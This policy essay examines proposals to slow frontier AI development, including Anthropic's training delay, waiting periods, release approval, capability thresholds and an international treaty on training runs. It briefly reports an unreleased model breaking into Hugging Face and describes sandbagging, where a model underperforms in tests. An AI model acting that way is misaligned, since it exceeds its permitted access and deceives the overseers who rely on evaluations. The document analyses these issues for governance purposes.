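Amodei wrote about 3,800 words in September and more than 4,000 in November. He explained why companies should slow down now, why they should not have done so in 2023, how they could avoid losing to China, and why nobody should infer that something had gone wrong. Trump answered in a few sentences, and Google DeepMind could present faster self-improvement as an achievement. This fits Grace's point that the burden of proof tends to fall on people who want slower AI.

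Other groups demanded that Anthropic justify continuing. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

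Amodei had already defended Anthropic's record in October, saying, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by China. In the November essay he again defended what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This can spread restraint without an agreement between rivals, and so without an antitrust problem.

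Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but doubts the strategy as a whole. By staying at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to go faster, and he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic may do more harm by speeding up its rivals than good by spreading its safety practices.

The White House expected companies to justify slowing down, while the protesters expected them to justify training more capable models. Anthropic was open to both complaints because it had promised to be careful and was also among the companies moving fastest.

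### Why companies would ask for a slowdown

The four executives' support for a *coordinated* slowdown fits well with models of the race, in which a company can want everyone to slow down together without being willing to stop alone. If companies simply pursued profit and saw continued development as the way to get it, their leaders would not have called for a slowdown.

Fear of AI is the simplest explanation for what the employees did. Coxon gave up a job over it. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10 per cent. But Trent doubts the company's motives and thinks slowing the frontier works as a "moat" that keeps competitors out.

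Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point that does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down, and it was preparing to sell its shares. A shared limit on the pace of development tends to preserve whatever lead a company has. Karpf agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous, but does not think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The desire to protect a lead explains Amodei's position better than Altman's, since a company that is behind has less reason to keep everyone's relative position fixed. It does not explain why Anthropic would delay its own model and give rivals time to catch up.

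Companies may also have wanted to avoid harsher rules. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Anthropic's lobbying gives this some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from the company. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than no bill. A month later Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, took a tougher position. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, which does not fit well with the idea that the company was trying to keep regulators away.

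Anthropic announced its delay nearly four weeks after the election, which rules out Sacks's suggestion that the campaign might be an "election-season psyop". By then, though, the Democrats had won control of Congress and stricter rules had become more likely, so a company hoping to influence those rules still had a reason to look responsible. Anthropic had also already raised its $81 billion.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the anonymous critic CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic is driven by both fear and ambition. In this account, the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then plans to pause and use its lead for safety research before racing again. The critic expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research.

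The size of Anthropic's sacrifice would help separate these motives, because people who act out of fear should accept larger losses than people who want good publicity. If Lifland is right that six weeks set dangerous capabilities back by only a few days, the company may not have given up much of its technical lead. It may lose more in sales, since customers could get the next model six weeks late. Either way, the sacrifice so far is small enough that a company could make it out of either caution or calculation.

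January will be a harder test, because Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it does so while OpenAI or Google is pulling ahead, it will be hard to argue that the company was only protecting its lead. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will have to rely on the evaluators to know whether it finished the safety work or became impatient.

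## Rules that make waiting the default

Anthropic can end its delay whenever it lik, and no rival has to copy the delay. A law could go further by requiring a decision before development can continue. In the earlier example with three veto players, moving the reversion point from 8 to 2 meant that deadlock kept development slow.

The table lists four devices for doing this.

| Device | What lets development continue | If nobody acts | How people evade it |
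|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A regulator approves the model | The model stays unreleased | Use the model inside the company |
| Waiting period | Time passes | The company goes ahead when the wait ends | Call a new model a minor update |
| Automatic stop at a threshold | The developer shows that its safeguards are good enough | Development stops | Test weakly, or rewrite the threshold |
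| Authority that expires | The legislature renews it | The authority lapses | Claim that the activity falls outside the law |

### Approval before release

The United States has used both defaults for new drugs. After a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

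In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative. She repeatedly asked for more information, which restarted the review period each time, and the application was still pending when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and it also required companies to show that the drug worked.

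The 1962 change made approval an act for which people could blame the FDA. Until then, an official could let a bad drug through by doing nothing, but now doing nothing kept good drugs from patients, who might never learn what they had missed. Omission bias therefore began to favour delay. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating it for failing to approve a drug.

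The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He calculated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries, so the law may not explain the whole decline.

A later estimate covers both kinds of error. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most about 56,000. By these figures, the FDA had been too slow, at least before 1992. But the FDA could withdraw a harmful drug, while it may be impossible to recall a dangerous AI model once copies have spread.

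In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate AI somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine models above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Testing would be mandatory, but a company could apparently release a tested model unless the government acted, which is closer to the drug law of 1938 than to the one of 1962.

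A rule about release also does not cover what happens before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Amodei's November essay proposes letting the government block training and internal use as well as release.

Any approval system needs tests that people trust. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for regulation describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors its system would depend on. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block under any procedure, because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He would still rather the government decided than the companies.

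### A fixed wait

Amodei's proposed waiting period aims at the use of AI to build better AI. It would work as follows.

1. A company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, it cannot use that model to improve future frontier models.
3. A qualified government agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
4. If the agency does nothing, the company can use the model for research when the wait ends.

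Stopping is therefore the default for two or three months, and then continuing is the default again. The agency has to find a reason to object before that period ends, as Kelsey did before 1962. Giving it the power to extend the wait matters more than the exact number of days.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new generation of models, but they add up slowly because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only a little worse. Each day of a 60-day wait delays ASI by about 2.1 days, compared with 2.6 for each day of a 14-day wait.

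Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. Both fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The effect also depends on what counts as a new model. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If the law covered only models at least 10 per cent better than the last one, a company could improve by 9 per cent eight times and nearly double its model's score without ever waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this.

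### Stopping at a threshold

AI companies themselves wrote the best-known rules for automatically stopping development. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level, the higher of two levels of dangerous capability, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

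OpenAI thus largely controlled the condition for restarting. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI then released the model. Its *Safety overview* calls GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level and lists stronger protections against misuse and stricter isolation during development. The release may be consistent with OpenAI's promise, which was to halt only until the safeguards were ready, but it means the threshold was a condition for continuing rather than a point at which OpenAI would stop for long.

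In 2023 Anthropic made a similar promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By November Anthropic's models had met its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, as Constantin notes. The company decided at the time to respond with the delay and the 14-day wait.

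It is easy for a company to promise to stop at a distant threshold. As the threshold gets closer, the losses from stopping become immediate, and a company that wrote the rule can change it. If Congress wrote the rule, changing it would require getting past the usual veto points in the legislative process.

Companies sometimes hold back a model without an automatic rule. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such judgement can catch problems that no threshold covers, but outsiders cannot rely on it.

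Another weakness of thresholds, whoever writes them, is that tests can understate a model's abilities. A company can test a model without trying hard to draw those abilities out. The model may also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. When sandbagging is a concern, OpenAI's framework suggests assuming the model is as capable as it might plausibly be.

### Permission that runs out

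The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War, is meant to end US involvement in a war if Congress cannot agree to continue it. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours, then withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the operation or extended the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it.

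Presidents have found ways around the deadline. The bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 lasted 78 days, and President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised it by funding it. Members of Congress sued, but an appeals court ruled that they lacked standing. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they were too limited to count as "hostilities".

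Congress could have cut off the money, but the president could have vetoed that too. So even though the law made stopping the default, ending a war against the president's wishes still required enough votes to override a veto. Nothing physically enforced the deadline on the sixtieth day, and the president, who had to obey it, also interpreted it.

An AI law could make licences to train frontier models expire every year. If all four independent bodies in the earlier example had to agree to renew them, the licences would lapse in 87 per cent of years. Real legislatures would probably renew them far more often, because a lapse would disrupt a huge industry. Companies might also copy Obama's approach and say their work was not "training".

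An expiry date helps restraint only if it applies to the permission to proceed. If a slowdown expired after two years, its opponents could end it by blocking renewal.

### A pause until somebody writes the rules

A government can also stop an activity until it has decided how to regulate it. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The decision followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox.

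The pause had no end date and never applied to privately funded research. Officials first wanted a study of the risks and benefits, and then a new policy. Meanwhile, they exempted some projects. They lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when a system for reviewing individual experiments was ready. Waiting remained the default for experiments covered by the new system, but it covered few, and the review panel considered only a handful in the following years.

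Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a similar pause for AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines three defaults.

- Nobody could ever build superintelligence, unless Congress changed the law.
- Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules.
- After that, companies would need the agency's approval before deploying advanced systems, as Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports.

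People who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify, so the permanent ban could cover much more than what people usually call superintelligence.

The temporary pause could also last a long time. Sylvester (2024) cites data showing that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. Under the bill, any delay by the agency would prolong the pause. Companies would press for quick rules, while people who wanted AI to stop would have a reason to deny the agency staff or money.

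Congress has sometimes used this pressure deliberately. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, discusses "hammer provisions", which attach an automatic consequence to a missed deadline. In 1984, for instance, Congress passed a ban on dumping untreated hazardous waste on land, which would take effect in stages unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards in time. Industry then wanted the standards as much as environmentalists did.

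An earlier Sanders bill would put pressure on Congress itself by stopping the construction of new AI data centres until lawmakers passed a law ensuring safety and prosperity, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Under the bill, congressional deadlock would prevent construction instead of letting it continue, as it does now.

### A treaty against the largest training runs

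In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would group training runs by the total number of calculations they use.

| Size of training run | Default under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Anyone can go ahead |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Nobody can start without approval and monitoring |
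| Above 10²⁴ | Nobody can start |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. As in the system Barnett describes, people could keep using safe existing models, but companies could not train successors on the same scale.

The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The limit is this low because it makes large runs slow. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, while a data centre with 10,000 chips could do it in about 28 hours.

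The same numbers make the treaty hard to enforce in large data centres. A forbidden run would use less than 4 per cent of the 7.2 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide in a month, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for over 96 per cent of those chip-hours. Better algorithms would also let companies do more with the same number of operations, so the draft restricts some research as well as training.

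A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the treaty. Scher and colleagues want few members to have a say over changes, so the council can adapt quickly. Having fewer vetoes would make it easier to tighten the limits, but also to loosen them if both countries lost patience.

### Proving that nothing is happening

Rivals need evidence of a slowdown before they can respond to it. They can see troops crossing a border, but there is nothing to see when a country doesn't start a training run. A single inspection could prove that a country had cheated, by finding a secret data centre, but it could not rule cheating out.

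*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a believable promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it had the ability. Two of the difficulties it describes apply equally to a promise to slow AI. The gains from breaking the promise may grow so large that the penalties no longer matter, and a sincere president may have a successor who wants to race.

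A president could publicly promise to hold back, hoping that the risk of punishment by voters ("audience costs") would make the promise credible. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. They also consider steps that would make the promise very difficult or impossible to break, similar to Libya's giving up its nuclear equipment.

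A law that makes waiting the default would help reassure rivals, because a future president could not repeal it alone. But they would still want to check that companies were obeying it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe several ways to check.

- Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Governments could do this immediately.
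- Data centres could record what every chip does, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work somewhere both sides trusted.
- Groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. They could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.
- A secure processor beside each chip could record its activity and control which other chips it worked with. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

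Most of the methods in the study need years of research before they can be used. Physical access can often replace the missing technology, but it requires governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Interviews and whistleblower protections could help detect research that leaves little trace on chips.

The secure processor could also avoid the main weakness of the War Powers Resolution, which is that someone has to enforce its deadline. If chips needed a fresh authorisation to keep working together, a missed renewal would stop a training run automatically.

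### What waiting would cost

Critics of waiting by default can point to the FDA, whose delays may have led to more deaths than its mistakes. Amodei also worries that regulators will hold up the medicines that AI discovers, because drug approval typically takes seven to eight years. He wants stricter rules for AI and faster approval for drugs. If reform cut a year from drug approval, patients would gain more time than the roughly four months they might lose to a 60-day wait.

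The devices also delay different things. Under Amodei's wait, customers could still use a new model, but the models after it would arrive later. The draft treaty would require giving up far more, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean losing useful capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

Established companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than new ones. Lawfare notes that Amodei wants rules to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A threshold based on computing power would do this, but it would start to apply to a challenger just as the challenger began to threaten the leaders. A waiting period that applied only to models better than any already in use could have the opposite effect, because the leader would have to wait while its competitors caught up.

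Foreign rivals are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 60-day wait that delayed American AI by 126 days would use up more than two thirds of that lead, if China did not wait too and its progress did not depend on copying American models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may justify a wait of a few months, but Scher and colleagues think every country would have to take part in a pause of many years.

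### Getting the new default past the old vetoes

However it is drafted, a law that makes waiting the default has to pass while continuing is still the default, so anyone who can block a slowdown can also block the law. Cappelletti reported in September that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass, and Congress had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

Congress changed the default for drugs in 1938 and 1962, and for war in 1973, each time after a disaster the public could see. There may never be an AI disaster large enough to persuade Congress but small enough to leave time to act. Supporters of a similar change for AI could have a bill ready in case there is one.

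Some changes need no new law. The government could pause the virus research without a vote in Congress because it was funding the work. AI companies depend much less on federal grants, but they want government contracts and federal land for data centres. A president could make a waiting period a condition of both, although a successor could drop it.

Supporters of a slowdown could also bargain with companies, many of which want one federal law in place of different state laws. But the federal law might override state laws at once, years before the tests and agency meant to justify it were ready. Congress could prevent this by letting states keep their powers until the federal system was working. Companies would then have a reason to help build that system, and states could still act if nobody built it.
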